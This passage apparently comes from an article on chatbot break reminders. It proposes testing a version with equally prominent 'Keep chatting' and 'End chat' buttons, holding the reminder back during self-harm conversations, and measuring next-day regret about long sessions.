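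A third group could see the same reminder with two equally prominent buttons, "Keep chatting" and "End chat". This would test the criticism of OpenAI's design. In every group, the software should hold back the reminder during a conversation about self-harm or another emergency.

Finally, the company should compare how often people in each group regret a long session the next day. If total time falls but just as many people regret staying, the reminder has probably shortened sessions for people who were happy to continue without helping those who wanted to stop.
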